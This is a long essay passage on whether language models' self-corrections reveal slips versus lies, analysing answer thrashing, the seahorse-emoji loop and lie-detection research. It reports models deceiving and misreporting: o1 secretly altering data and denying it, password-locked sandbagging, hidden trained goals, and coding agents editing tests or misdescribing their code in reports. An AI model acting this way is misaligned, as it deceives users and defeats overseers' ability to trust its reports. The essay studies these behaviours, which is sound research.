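Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with Claude Opus 4.6, prints parts of the transcript. The model had to find the area of a triangle, S, and had reached −½S = −12. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, but the model wrote 48. It redid the multiplication and got 24, then gave a final answer of 48 cm². It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident," and gave 48 again. It corrected this to 24, then wrote in capitals that it had just typed 48 once more. It suggested that a demon had possessed it and proposed accepting 48 and moving on. The closing lines correctly derive S = 24 and then give the area as 48.

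Anthropic calls this behaviour "answer thrashing" and had also seen it in the previous model, Opus 4.5. The transcript contains interruptions, retractions and repairs, but the repairs don't last. The model was able to write "24", since it did so several times.

Anthropic traces this behavior to the training data, where the stored answer to the problem was wrong. Reinforcement learning used that answer to set the model's reward, which was higher for 48, so the model learned to say 48 even though its own calculation still gave 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with wrong stored answers.

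Two methods of looking inside the model supported this explanation. An attribution graph traces an output back to the internal features, or patterns of activation, that contributed to it. In this transcript, the graph traced the answer "48" to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. For one token of the problem, its descriptions included "the standard answer is 48". An oracle's description can be wrong, but here the attribution graph also suggests that the model had memorised the number.

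### Was 48 a slip?

The answer 48 was a slip if the model's calculation defines what it was set to say, since the calculation gave 24. It may not have been a slip if next-token probabilities define what the model was set to say, because the memorised answer probably made 48 the likeliest token. The calculation reading fits Amaya's account of human slips, in which habit takes over from a plan, as when someone who has decided on a milkshake walks to the usual salad bar. But a person who remembers the milkshake can usually go and get one, whereas Opus noticed its error, tried again, and repeated the memorised number.

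A less innocent explanation is that the model could have learned to act like a student who knows the answer key is wrong but writes 48 to get the mark. Its last answer would then be a lie, because it would be presenting as true a number it believed was false. The transcript gives this some support, since the model wrote in advance that it was going to put 48 in its response. However, the reason it gave was that its fingers were possessed, and the printed lines don't mention a grader or a reward. The early 48s look like slips, but the last one is harder to classify because the model had already announced it. The repair test therefore has to be applied to each output separately, as with the model that replaces "Canberra" with "Sydney".

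### Rarer in a later model, and not only with numbers

Anthropic described the same behaviour in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also from 2026. In these cases, "the model intends to say a certain word, but outputs a different one", then recognises the mistake and repeatedly fails to fix it. Anthropic estimated that this happened in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than with Opus 4.6, whose rate would therefore be roughly 0.03%. It did not expect to see this behaviour at an appreciable level in real use of either model.

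These figures cover only conspicuous episodes, so they don't show how often models notice an error and fail to correct it. They would leave out cases where a model objected once and then continued, or detected an error internally but wrote nothing about it.

In most cases, Mythos Preview recovered and gave the user the right response. Occasionally it gave up and returned an empty answer, such as an empty list. This doesn't complete the task, but it doesn't leave the user with a false claim either, so it is better evidence against an intent to mislead than a complaint in the model's reasoning, which the user may never read.

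Anthropic also revised its explanation because some episodes involved variable names in code rather than wrongly labelled answers, which suggested that memorised sequences in general could cause thrashing. In one example described in *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of the card's findings, the model kept writing "81.0 mW" although it had narrowed the answer to 405 or 810 mW. Apparently it could reject the wrong number without having settled on the right one, just as Gemma rejected an answer it couldn't replace.

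In the other example, the model was trying to write the variable name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but kept producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". A variable name doesn't assert anything, so typing the wrong one isn't a lie. This makes it easier to believe that a model can repeat an unwanted output without a motive to deceive.

Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 described "qualitatively similar" behaviour with a different cause. Anthropic was developing a safeguard to stop people using the model to build advanced AI systems. Early prototypes altered the model's capabilities while it was running, which caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress. The version Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress, and the company later replaced it. So outside interference with a model's reasoning may also cause it to get stuck this way, without any memorised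 answer.

### Loops that only look similar

A model that keeps reversing itself may still be writing what it means. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a transcript in which the model repeatedly declares a choice about network addresses final, then reopens it. It swears in frustration and promises to make no more changes. But the model seems to have kept changing its mind, with each version matching what it had decided at that moment. Opus 4.6, by contrast, kept writing something other than what it had calculated.

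A model can also repeat an error because it has detected a contradiction but not the mistake that caused it. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) examines a student model trained to imitate a stronger one, QwQ-32B. In two continuations of an unfinished solution, the student derived the same wrong condition and reached the same contradiction two or three more times before it detected the mistake. The stronger model, continuing the student's text, found and fixed the mistake immediately in all five attempts. The student had detected the contradiction but not yet the error behind it, so its repetition is little evidence of whether it would correct an error once it found it.

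Other models depart from their reasoning without objecting. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), a model reasons about who founded a jazz group called the Red Hot Peppers and tentatively settles on Freddie Keppard, but its final answer is Fred Hager. The answer conflicts with the reasoning, as with 24 and 48, but the printed example doesn't show that the model noticed. Hager could be a slip, or the model could have changed its mind without saying so. The objections in the Opus transcript rule out an unannounced change of mind, at least for the early 48s.

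### The emoji that does not exist

Unicode, the standard that defines which emoji exist, has no seahorse emoji. Language models often say there is one, and many people are sure they remember it. When asked to show it, a model may print a tropical fish, say that this is wrong, print a horse, and say that this is wrong too.

Theia Vogel's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) investigated how this happens in Llama-3.3-70B using the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into the tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. The results suggested that the model was combining the idea of a seahorse with the idea of an emoji, just as it would combine "fish" and "emoji" to produce the fish emoji.

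The difference comes at the output step, where the model compares its final internal representation with a stored vector for each token and gives the highest probability to the closest match. A representation of a fish emoji can match a real emoji, but there is no seahorse emoji, so the closest match is a different one, perhaps a fish or a horse. Once that emoji is in the text, the model can recognise that it isn't a seahorse.

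This case combines an honest false belief that a seahorse emoji exists with something like a slip, because the fish the model produces doesn't match its internal representation. The model is right to object to the fish, but trying again can't succeed. Anscombe's shopper would be in the same position if his list included a product that nobody makes. He could put the nearest substitute in his basket, notice that it was wrong, and swap it for another. To stop, he would have to change the list. The model can escape its loop by concluding that there is no seahorse emoji, which corrects its belief as well as its output.

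Vogel's readings explain why the model prints the wrong emoji better than they explain why it then objects. They show what the model represents before it prints the fish, but the idea that reading the fish makes it object is an inference from its behaviour. The readings also come from an open model, whereas some of the most striking loops come from commercial chatbots, whose activations outsiders can't inspect.

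No model can produce a seahorse emoji, because none exists, so failing to produce one is not evidence of how ready a model is to correct itself. Opus 4.6, however, could have output the right answer, 24. Its failure to settle on 24 is therefore more puzzling, and explaining it depends on the evidence about the memorised 48.

### Objecting in the open

A liar who wanted someone to believe that the area was 48 would have little reason to say that it was 24 and that 48 was an accident. A model's open objection to its own answer is therefore good evidence that it isn't hiding the error. Silence is less informative, because models leave most of their errors uncorrected whether or not they have a reason to deceive.

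How much an objection proves also depends on who can read it. Opus 4.6 objected in its reasoning, but the last lines of the transcript, which appear to be its response to the user, give 48 without comment. Those lines include the step that yields 24, so a careful reader could find the contradiction, but someone who looked only at the final answer would get no warning. The objections show that the model wasn't hiding the error from anyone reading its reasoning, but not that it was open with the user. The seahorse objections, by contrast, usually appear in the reply, where the user can see them.

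Both cases also show that a test for slips should count a retraction or a serious attempt at repair, even when the right answer never follows. If the test required a completed repair, the early 48s would fail it despite the model's efforts to correct them. Nobody would take the repeated failed attempts of people with conduction aphasia as a sign of dishonesty.

If dispositions can have internal masks, Opus may have had a disposition to replace 48 with 24 that the memorised answer masked. On Handfield's view, Opus lacked that disposition, even though it kept trying to make the change. On either view, it could still have a disposition to object to 48, which it reliably did, so the test works better if it checks whether the model objects to an error rather than whether it replaces it.

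But an objection is easier to fake than a lasting correction. A model could write "no, that's wrong" and then repeat a falsehood to deceive people. With Opus 4.6, the "say 48" feature offers an independent explanation for its failed attempts to correct itself. Without such evidence, a model that objects to a false claim and then repeats it may have slipped twice or may be lying.

### Are the objections just learned text?

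Opus 4.6 has no fingers, so its statement that they were possessed can't be literally true. A sceptic who thinks that models copy their corrections from human writing could say that it copied this outburst too. Once a text contains several rounds of errors and complaints, another round is a likely continuation. On this reading, the model was imitating a frustrated typist, and its objections are not evidence that it monitored its output.

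Some of the internal evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic found that a feature related to self-deprecating admissions of error, usually about misspeaking or mistyping, was active in many thrashing transcripts. It could reflect a detected mistake or just the style of an apology. Another feature, for panic and anxiety, was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress, so it isn't specific to thrashing.

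The model's own account is weak evidence. In an interview before its release, one instance of Opus 4.6 described thrashing as "knowing what's right, being unable to act on it". But Anthropic had shown drafts of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed, so this one could have been paraphrasing what it had read.

The sceptic still has to explain why the model mostly objected to the number that was wrong. To object to 48 and not 24, it had to detect which one conflicted with its calculation. It could have done this by rereading, since both numbers were already in the text, and the consistency heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues found in smaller models make a similar comparison. If so, the model inferred "by accident" from the transcript rather than reporting what it had intended. It would still have detected the error, but its complaints would no longer be evidence that it was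 comparing its words with a plan.

There is also evidence that models can register errors without learning to do so from human apologies. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) discusses small models trained only on correct solutions to maths problems, so they never saw a mistake being corrected. A probe read from their activations whether they could calculate a given quantity yet, with 99% accuracy across all the quantities in a problem. When a model mistakenly started to define a quantity it couldn't yet calculate, the probe detected the error about 60% of the time, as soon as the model had written the quantity's name. The paper calls this a "regretful" pattern. If larger models have similar signals, they may detect errors themselves, even though they learned from people how to word their complaints.

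Measurements from Mythos Preview are consistent with this but don't establish it. Anthropic averaged the model's internal representations of emotions over 40 examples of thrashing. The representations of "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high during the loop, and returned to normal when it recovered. A rise at the error, before any written complaint, would be hard to explain as a reaction to the model's own angry text, but it could still be part of predicting an angry complaint.

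## Do models that deceive take their false statements back?

Claude Opus 4.6 objected openly to a wrong number that it had no evident reason to defend. The repair test also requires that models leave their falsehoods uncorrected when they mean to mislead. Researchers have studied many lying models, but mostly by questioning them afterwards, and the models then admit anywhere from almost none to almost all of their lies. Almost no one has measured how often a model takes back a deliberate falsehood in the same reply, before anyone asks.

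Even a low rate of taking back lies would matter, because models correct so few of their honest errors. Theron's four models used backtracking phrases after 0.5% to 7.7% of their maths mistakes. Suppose models correct slips at those rates and take back 2% of their lies. A correction would then be evidence of a slip in two of the models, which would correct slips about 2 and 4 times as often as lies, and evidence of a lie in the other two.

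### Instructed, trained and chosen lies

A researcher who wants to study lying can tell a model to lie, train it to lie, or put it in a situation where lying would serve its goal. A retraction would mean something different in each case. A model told to call Sydney Australia's capital can retract the claim only by disobeying. A model trained to give a wrong answer may have come to believe it or may produce it from habit, as Opus 4.6 apparently produced 48. A lie that a model chooses under pressure is the closest to ordinary human lying, because nobody has told the model to say anything false.

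Results from lies a model is told to tell may not apply to lies it chooses to tell. An internal signal of instructed lying may track obedience to the word "lie" and not deception itself, as Glover points out in *Caught and Corrected*, a post on the research of a company Glover founded. Glover put four open models through 48 conversations in which they learned something awkward, such as a defect in a battery they were selling, and then had to answer a direct question about it. Nothing told them to lie, but all four deceived in a substantial share of their replies.

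Glover then built a steering vector from the honest and deceptive answers and used it to push the models towards honesty. This time the prompt also ordered them to keep the problem hidden. Steering raised the share of honest replies from at most 7% to between 77% and 99%, depending on the model, whereas a written request for honesty produced 1% to 11%. The models evidently had the truth available. Glover steered them while they were writing the reply, so they told the truth instead of lying and had nothing to take back, whereas Yang and Jia steered at the end of a finished answer.

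Glover's models mostly hid the awkward fact and less often invented a false one. When asked for an error rate that was actually 12%, the smallest model mentioned a slight uptick and gave no current figure. Such a reply misleads, but it may contain no false statement for the repair test to classify. The same problem affects OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, which counts deliberate withholding of information as well as distortion, and found such behaviour in several models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.

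### How can anyone tell that a model disbelieves its answer?

Anthropic's suite of lying models, published by Wang and colleagues in November 2025, contains five settings in which Claude models state falsehoods. Its definition of lying is broad enough to include moments of confusion. Two settings use the released Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the other three use specially trained models. In each setting, the researchers needed evidence that the model knew its statement was false.

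| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it knows better |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | Picks the wrong multiple-choice answer when the user hints at a harmful purpose | Answers correctly when the question has neutral wording |
| MASK | Misstates a fact while playing a role, such as a campaign worker | States the fact correctly in a separate exchange without that pressure |
| Password Lock | Does worse at maths unless the prompt contains a password, because of training | Solves the same problem at least 75% of the time with the password |
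| Secret Side Constraint | Follows encrypted instructions but denies knowing of them, because of training | Obeys new instructions written in the same cipher |
| Auditing game | Hides a trained-in goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scores its replies | Hints at the goal when researchers write the start of its reply or have it speak as another character |

Much of this evidence concerns stored knowledge, and doesn't show that the model represented the wrong answer as false while giving it. Wang and colleagues discuss this problem most fully for Password Lock, where wrong answers are the model's normal behaviour. The model might believe those answers, or become confused while solving the problem, or its beliefs might depend so much on context that none counts as its real belief.

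The researchers looked for hidden knowledge in that setting by having the model write the user's next message. This imaginary user rejected 77% of the wrong solutions, but it also rejected 40% of the correct ones, so an objection was only about twice as likely after a wrong solution.

Some of the settings leave the model almost no room to take back a false statement. In Harm Pressure, the expected answer was a single letter, and the researchers began Claude's reply with an opening bracket because it often refused to answer otherwise. In one MASK question, the campaign worker is told to answer yes or no and "literally say nothing else". The models also had their reasoning switched off by default. A lack of retractions under these conditions would not show that the model was unwilling to make one.

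### Getting a lying model to tell the truth

Across the five settings, the models gave honest answers 27% of the time on average. The most effective single remedy was further training on prompts that encouraged deception, paired with honest replies. In one example, a model has instructions to play down dangerous car faults and tells a driver with grinding brakes to carry on as usual. When the user asks whether that advice was completely honest, the model admits it wasn't. This training raised the average to 52%, and adding a prompt that announced an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. More complicated methods, including steering, did worse.

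In these training examples, the model admits nothing until someone asks. The evaluation checks whether the modified model answers honestly in a new reply, so it doesn't measure retraction either.

The researchers also asked the models to judge whether their own statements were false. The average AUROC was 0.82 without any remedy and 0.88 with the best one, where 0.5 is chance. Training a model to lie did not reliably teach it to defend its lies elsewhere, although the researchers hadn't tried hard to produce a model that would. The models were better at spotting their lies in a quoted transcript than when the user asked about them in the same conversation. Tsui found a similar blind spot for planted mistakes, so models' difficulty in disowning their latest statement isn't limited to lies.

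Models also disown deceptive replies when they see them out of context. *Confidently Deceptive* showed two models pairs of their own replies to the same item, one that a monitor had flagged as deceptive and one that it had cleared. The models had to predict which reply they would give, without being told who had written them. One model chose the deceptive reply at most 8% of the time. The other mostly rejected it too, except in one set of about 30 pairs, where it was at chance. So a reply that a model disowns may still be its own lie. Claude's disavowal of the planted word "bread" came from a different kind of test, but a reader couldn't tell from the two denials alone which one concerned a slip.

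### Denial under questioning

Some models keep up a deception when challenged. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes tests by Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates models for deception. Apollo told o1 to pursue a goal strongly, then gave it a data-processing task and evidence that the user wanted something else. In 19% of cases, o1 appeared to do the task but subtly altered the data to suit its own goal. When Apollo confronted it about these alterations, o1 denied them or made up an explanation 99% of the time. Without the instruction to pursue the goal strongly, it altered the data in 6% of cases and kept up the deception in 95% of those.

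The model chose these lies, and the result fits what we would expect from the repair test. When told to check its answers, Gemma 3 27B rejected about a third of its wrong ones, while o1 admitted about 1% of its deceptions. But these are different models, and they faced different questions. An earlier release, o1-preview, altered the data more often than o1 did and then deceived Apollo in 71% of cases. In two other scenarios, o1-preview never deceived its questioners, whereas o1 deceived them in 98% and 100% of cases. Those figures rest on few examples, because the misconduct occurred in only 2% to 5% of runs. Still, they suggest that admission depends heavily on the model and not only on whether it has lied.

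Instructed lies are less stable. In *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Deception Attacks*, Vaugrante, Carlon and colleagues (2025) told several models to give misleading answers to trivia, translation and maths questions, and to stay consistent. They counted a wrong answer as deceptive if the same model answered correctly without the instruction. They then gave the model an unrelated task and asked it a question related to the first. After lying once, o1 lied again 91% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro lied in about 80% to 99% of their first answers, but lied again in only 7% to 8% of cases.

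Llama and Gemini may not have been admitting their earlier lies when they later answered truthfully, since a model can give a true answer without retracting a false one. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to recall the instruction and build on their earlier answer at the same time. If so, they stopped deceiving because they lost track, and a test that counted any later true answer as a correction would mistake their earlier lies for slips.

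Admissions can also be false. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) had models play a game with hidden teams. When other players asked, Claude Sonnet 3.7 said plainly that it was aligned with the Liars. Qwen2.5-72B falsely confessed to much the same thing and promised to be transparent, but it was leading the opposing team and wanted the Liars' support. As with the woman who changed "cellar" to "Leeds", a listener would already need to know the truth to tell whether the speaker had moved toward it or away from it.

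### Models trained to confess

Developers can make models much more likely to confess when asked. In OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its answer when a system message asked for one. The confession reported whether the model had followed its instructions. A separate judge rewarded it only for honesty, and its contents could not affect the reward for the main answer.

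In one example, a user wants a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. In its reasoning, the model notes that exact counts are hard to ensure and that it may have to approximate. It then writes the letter and puts "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as though it had counted. When the system message arrives, the model reports that it did not comply. The labels may have been lies or signs of indifference, but the model left them in the letter and admitted the failure only when asked.

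In tests meant to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all cases, so the share of violations it did not confess to must be larger. If it had broken its instructions in half the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of the violations.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give separate rates for mistakes and deliberate violations, but it says that almost all the missing confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. This suggests that the model was more likely to confess a deliberate violation than an honest mistake, probably because it has to know about a violation to confess it. That is the reverse of the pattern the repair test is meant to detect. The repair test allows for this by considering only errors that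 the model registers, but anyone who compared overall admission rates would get the answer backwards.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found a more direct connection between admitting errors and admitting deception. They trained GPT-4.1 on 385 school-level questions, each shown once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly. The training did not involve a hidden objective.

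The model then received tasks with a secret aim, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and instructions to keep that aim confidential. Before the training, it never admitted the aim when asked. Afterwards it nearly always did, and when there was no secret aim, it falsely admitted one in at most 1% of cases. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret aims it admitted with the share of its admissions that were accurate, rose from 0 to 0.98. The training did not make it less likely to carry out the secret aim.

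Training the model to admit wrong answers therefore also led it to admit deception. But the researchers had supplied those wrong answers, for easy questions that the model could probably answer, so it may have learned to be truthful about statements it knew were false rather than about ordinary mistakes. If admissions generalise this easily, a model's admission that a statement was false is poor evidence of whether the statement was a mistake or a lie. The model also denied its secret objective more often when the researchers began with an open question about it instead of a multiple-choice one.

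### What models volunteer

The closest measurements of unprompted disclosure come from agents, models that use tools to carry out a task and then report on it. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave seven models programming tasks in which one of the five tests contradicted the written specification. A model could pass all the tests only by breaking the specification or editing the test file, which it had been told not to touch. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, while the other five models cheated in 467 of 600.

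The models had to submit a report, but nobody asked whether they had cheated. Two models judged the reports, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the five that had cheated. The judges found that 55% of the reports disclosed the special treatment of the faulty test at least partly, 30% explained the conflict clearly, and 22% misrepresented the code as following the specification. Kimi K3 disclosed the special treatment at least partly in all 83 of its cheating episodes, and Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in 14% of its 120. Ozer and Nti added this analysis after reading the transcripts, so they treat it as exploratory.

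That 55% is far above the rate at which Theron's models backtracked after maths errors. The tasks and models are too different for a direct comparison, but much of the gap is probably because the agents knew what they were doing. Theron's models rarely showed signs of noticing their mistakes, whereas in 97% of the cheating episodes the agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the conflict. Here too, the models were fairly open about what they had done knowingly.

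Disclosing a violation differs from retracting a false statement, however. A model that rewrites its code to satisfy a faulty test and reports that all the tests pass has made a true but misleading statement. The 101 reports that misrepresented the code are closer to lies. But the judges put each report in a single category, so the results can't show whether any report contained a false claim that the model then withdrew.

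A model can leave a problem out of its answer but admit it when asked directly. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs in which an agent had requested a broader set of data that never arrived. Each log ended with a question that only the missing data could answer. The model left the problem out of 73 answers and relied on the older, narrower results. When Rocchia asked it directly in a separate check on 110 logs, the model said every time that data was missing. Adding "Be honest in your response" to the task cut the omissions from 73 to 9, although most of the answers still gave the old result with a caveat.

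Rocchia also had the model add a structured record to its reply, with a place for anything unresolved. The model mentioned the missing data in the record in 30 of 100 cases, and in all 30 it also mentioned it in the answer. In the other 70, it recorded that nothing was unresolved. Unlike the confessions that OpenAI trained models to write, these records disclosed nothing that the answers had left out.

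The direct question may have drawn the model's attention to a gap it hadn't considered while answering, so the omissions may not be concealment, even though they look like it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports guessing-game and stock-trading experiments in which models' behavior looked deceptive but lacked the internal mechanism that would make it deception. A difference between what a model volunteers and what it says when asked isn't enough to show that it lied.

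How often a model admits its failures can also depend on chance during training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had learned to report its failures, then trained it further on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding it only for solving them. They repeated this 20 times. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted, unprompted and in the same reply, ranged from 26% to 90%. The models falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures. Even when the researchers restarted training from one saved point and changed only the later random choices, admission rates ranged from 11% to 88% in the most extreme case.

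These were failures, and Feng and colleagues couldn't tell whether a silent model had missed its error or noticed it and said nothing. Inserting the paragraph break that usually came before a report made admissions more common, much as inserting "Wait" makes corrections more common. So two models with the same design and training method and similar ability can differ greatly in how often they admit an error, for reasons unrelated to any aim to mislead. The rate at which a model retracts lies would be hard to interpret without knowing how often the same trained model retracts honest errors.

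### A falsehood and its correction in one reply

A model that retracted a deliberate lie unprompted would be a counterexample to the repair test. The closest case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Vaugrante and colleagues also told to deceive. It either refused or announced what it was doing. Given 314 + 527, it said it would claim the answer was 731, then added that this was incorrect and the sum was 841. The researchers left Claude out of their results for this reason, so there is no figure for how often this happened.

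The reply resembles a repair because it gives a false answer and then the right one, with no request to check. But Claude said in advance that it was about to deceive the user, so it never presented 731 as true. Under the definition used for the repair test, 731 was therefore not a lie, and it was not a slip either, because Claude said what it intended to say. Kimi's reports also resemble repairs but don't qualify, because Kimi disclosed deliberate cheating without withdrawing a false claim.

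In a real counterexample, Claude would state 731 as the answer, with no warning, and then take it back while the instruction to deceive still applied. This is easy to imagine in a model whose developers trained it to be honest and whose operator tells it to lie, since it might follow the operator at first and then its training. The model would have represented 841, written 731 and corrected it unprompted. This would look like a slip, although the model was lying when it wrote 731.

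## How should a repair test be run, and how much can its result show?

A fair repair test would collect slips and lies from the same model, let the model continue after each one without hinting at an error, and compare how often it corrected slips with how often it corrected lies. No published study seems to have done this. Without those two rates, we can't tell how strong the evidence from a correction is. With made-up but reasonable rates, a correction would be good evidence of a slip, but the lack of one would be very weak evidence of a lie.

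Researchers have rarely studied slips and lies side by side. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) says that earlier honesty benchmarks often confuse a model's lack of knowledge with active deception, and *Can LLMs Lie?* warns that most papers don't separate lying from hallucination. OpenAI trained a model to confess on request and tested it on both honest confusion and deliberate misconduct. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons why the model admitted misconduct more reliably than confusion. A model that cheated on purpose can easily show how it cheated, and an honest confession earns a reward without reducing what the model gained by cheating. A model has no similar incentive to interrupt an itinerary and correct itself.

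A test of spontaneous repair could run as follows:

1. Ask the model about a set of facts in separate exchanges, and keep the facts it consistently gets right.
2. Collect false statements about those facts that the model produced itself, some with a motive to mislead and some without.
3. Use a probe to read whether the model represented each statement as false when it made it.
4. Restart the model right after the statement and let it continue, with no comment or question.
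5. Record whether it detected the conflict, whether it retracted the statement, and whether any correction moved towards what it believes.
6. Repeat this with true statements, and with the motive to mislead added or removed.

Feng and colleagues found that saved copies of a model can differ widely in how often they admit failure, so all the statements should come from one copy.

### Establishing what the model believes

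Direct questions are the easier part. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) treats a model's belief as the answer it gives when not under pressure to lie, provided that this is consistent with its answers to related questions. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues sampled five answers to each question under a neutral prompt. For the itinerary, a researcher could ask the model several times what Australia's capital is, whether Sydney is the capital, and where the parliament sits.

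Those answers show only stored knowledge. The researcher needs a probe to find out what the model believed as it wrote "Sydney", and existing probes often respond to something other than belief. The same team tested eight of them in three situations that separated truth from something that usually accompanies it. In the first, earlier examples had rewarded wrong answers, which made a false answer more likely than a true one. In the second, the model played a character who privately held a false belief. In the third, the model had to put its answer in square brackets, and only the wrong answer was in square brackets. Every existing probe failed at least one test, but a new one the team designed passed all three.

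Such failures could ruin a comparison of slips and lies. A slip that the software picked by chance is an unlikely word, while a lie told on instruction is a likely output that follows the instruction. A probe that tracked likelihood or compliance with instructions might score the slip as false and the lie as true. The researcher would then mistake the lie for an honest false belief and discard it. A probe should therefore pass these tests on the model under study before anyone uses it to sort statements.

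Wording can also distort a probe's results. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) built several candidate lie detectors by having the model play deceptive and honest characters. It then compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies from a Llama model, all worded "I do not know the answer." On these replies, the three main detectors did no better than random directions in the model's activations.

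Another detector was built from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial, which was a lie only for the questions the model could answer. The detector separated lies from honest denials clearly on two of four models and narrowly on a third. In a comparison of six detectors on a wider range of lies, none caught half of the lies on any model when the threshold allowed only 1% false alarms. A probe can show that two groups of statements differ on average, but it can't confirm whether a particular statement is a lie. A repair test should therefore report results for groups and keep doubtful cases separate.

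### Finding slips and lies to compare

The clearest slips occur when the model gave the right word a high probability but the software happened to pick a wrong one. A researcher can find them by recording the probabilities as the model writes. This method misses errors caused by strong associations, so the sample should also include errors that a validated probe marks as false and that the model had no reason to make.

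Known lies need the same care, because a model trained to say something false may have come to believe it. Cooney surveyed seven families of openly available models that developers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to deny. Cooney tested for these beliefs with tasks that depend on them. One set of models had learned to treat the user as a woman, or as a man, and to deny knowing the user's gender. A model that believes the user is a woman should choose feminine endings when it translates her account of a trip to the bakery into French. Models built on an older version of Qwen acted on the hidden belief in 60% of such tasks, and models built on a newer version did so in 78%.

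Cooney acknowledges that this check leaves the best-hidden lies out of the sample, because researchers can verify a lie only if the model reveals its contrary belief somewhere. If models that hide their beliefs well also retract fewer lies, the test will overestimate how often models retract lies.

The lies in a repair test should include some that the model was not instructed to tell. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed and uninstructed deception in one Llama model. The activation directions for the two kinds had a cosine of about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. Probes trained on uninstructed deception classified instructed deception with 98% accuracy, but probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89% on uninstructed deception. When the probes also had to classify whether the model had invented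 something or left something out, those trained on instructed deception recognised only 16% of the uninstructed inventions. A repair test needs inventions, because an omission leaves no false statement to retract. The model rarely invented anything without being instructed to, so collecting enough of these lies could be the hardest practical step.

Existing benchmarks can supply some of the others. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK contains over 1,500 examples in six categories, one of which tests whether a model doubles down on a falsehood it generated earlier. None of these categories consists of slips.

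Adding a motive to mislead also changes the conversation in other ways. A model told to sell a faulty battery might sound more confident about everything, and so correct fewer of its slips. Comparing its lies with slips from an ordinary chat would then confuse the effect of lying with the effect of the sales instructions. A better test would compare two errors in the same conversation, such as a false claim that the battery is safe and a wrong closing time for the shop, which doesn't help sell the battery. If the model corrected closing times but never claims about the battery, that would be much stronger evidence than a difference between two sets of chats.

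### Letting the model continue, and scoring what it does

Unlike with human subjects, a researcher can copy a conversation with a language model. The researcher can let the model continue undisturbed in one copy and ask it in another whether it meant to say "Sydney". The question can help to show whether the model is able to detect the error, and it can't affect the first copy. A probe reading taken just after the statement gives evidence of detection that doesn't depend on a question.

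*Honest but Wrong* distinguishes an assertion the speaker still believes from one the speaker has stopped believing but not retracted. When scoring the undisturbed copy, only the second should count as a failure to repair. If the model still represents "Sydney" as correct at the end of the reply, it had nothing to correct.

Scorers also need a strict definition of retraction. Yang and Jia gave their automated judge an example in which a model was asked to name a football manager born in Sydney. It named Guus Hiddink and added that he was born in Melbourne, near Sydney. They told the judge to count this as a retraction because the added detail conflicts with the request. But the model doesn't say that its answer is wrong, and may not have detected the error. A second automated judge agreed with the first in about 97% of roughly 6,000 cases. This shows that the judges applied the rule consistently,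 but it doesn't show that the rule picks out only acknowledged errors. A repair test should count open admissions and conflicting details separately.

The scorer should also record whether each correction moves toward or away from the model's belief, because a liar can correct a true word back to the planned lie. To do this, the scorer should compare the old and new statements with the belief recorded in the first step, without knowing whether they came from the slip group or the lie group.

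### What a repair would be worth

Once researchers have measured how often a model repairs its slips and its lies, they can calculate how far a repair should change anyone's mind:

odds of a slip after a repair = odds of a slip before × (share of slips repaired ÷ share of lies repaired)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, a repair gives no evidence about whether the statement was a slip or a lie. The further it rises above 1, the more strongly a repair suggests that the statement was a slip.

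Suppose a model has made 100 slips and 100 lies, and it repairs 26% of the slips and 2% of the lies. A repaired statement then has a 26 in 28 chance, or 93%, of being a slip. The likelihood ratio is 13, which is 26% divided by 2%. The model leaves 74 slips and 98 lies unrepaired, so an unrepaired statement has a 57% chance of being a lie, up from 50% before the test.

Neither rate comes from a real repair test. The 26% is Llama's retraction rate for errors that nobody has shown to be slips, and the 2% is invented. If the model repaired 15% of its lies instead of 2%, the likelihood ratio would fall from 13 to 1.7. A repaired statement would then be a slip only 63% of the time, and an unrepaired one would be a lie 53% of the time.

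The next table shows other combinations. As stand-ins for slips, the first column uses retraction rates that Yang and Jia measured for different models. The values in the second column are invented.

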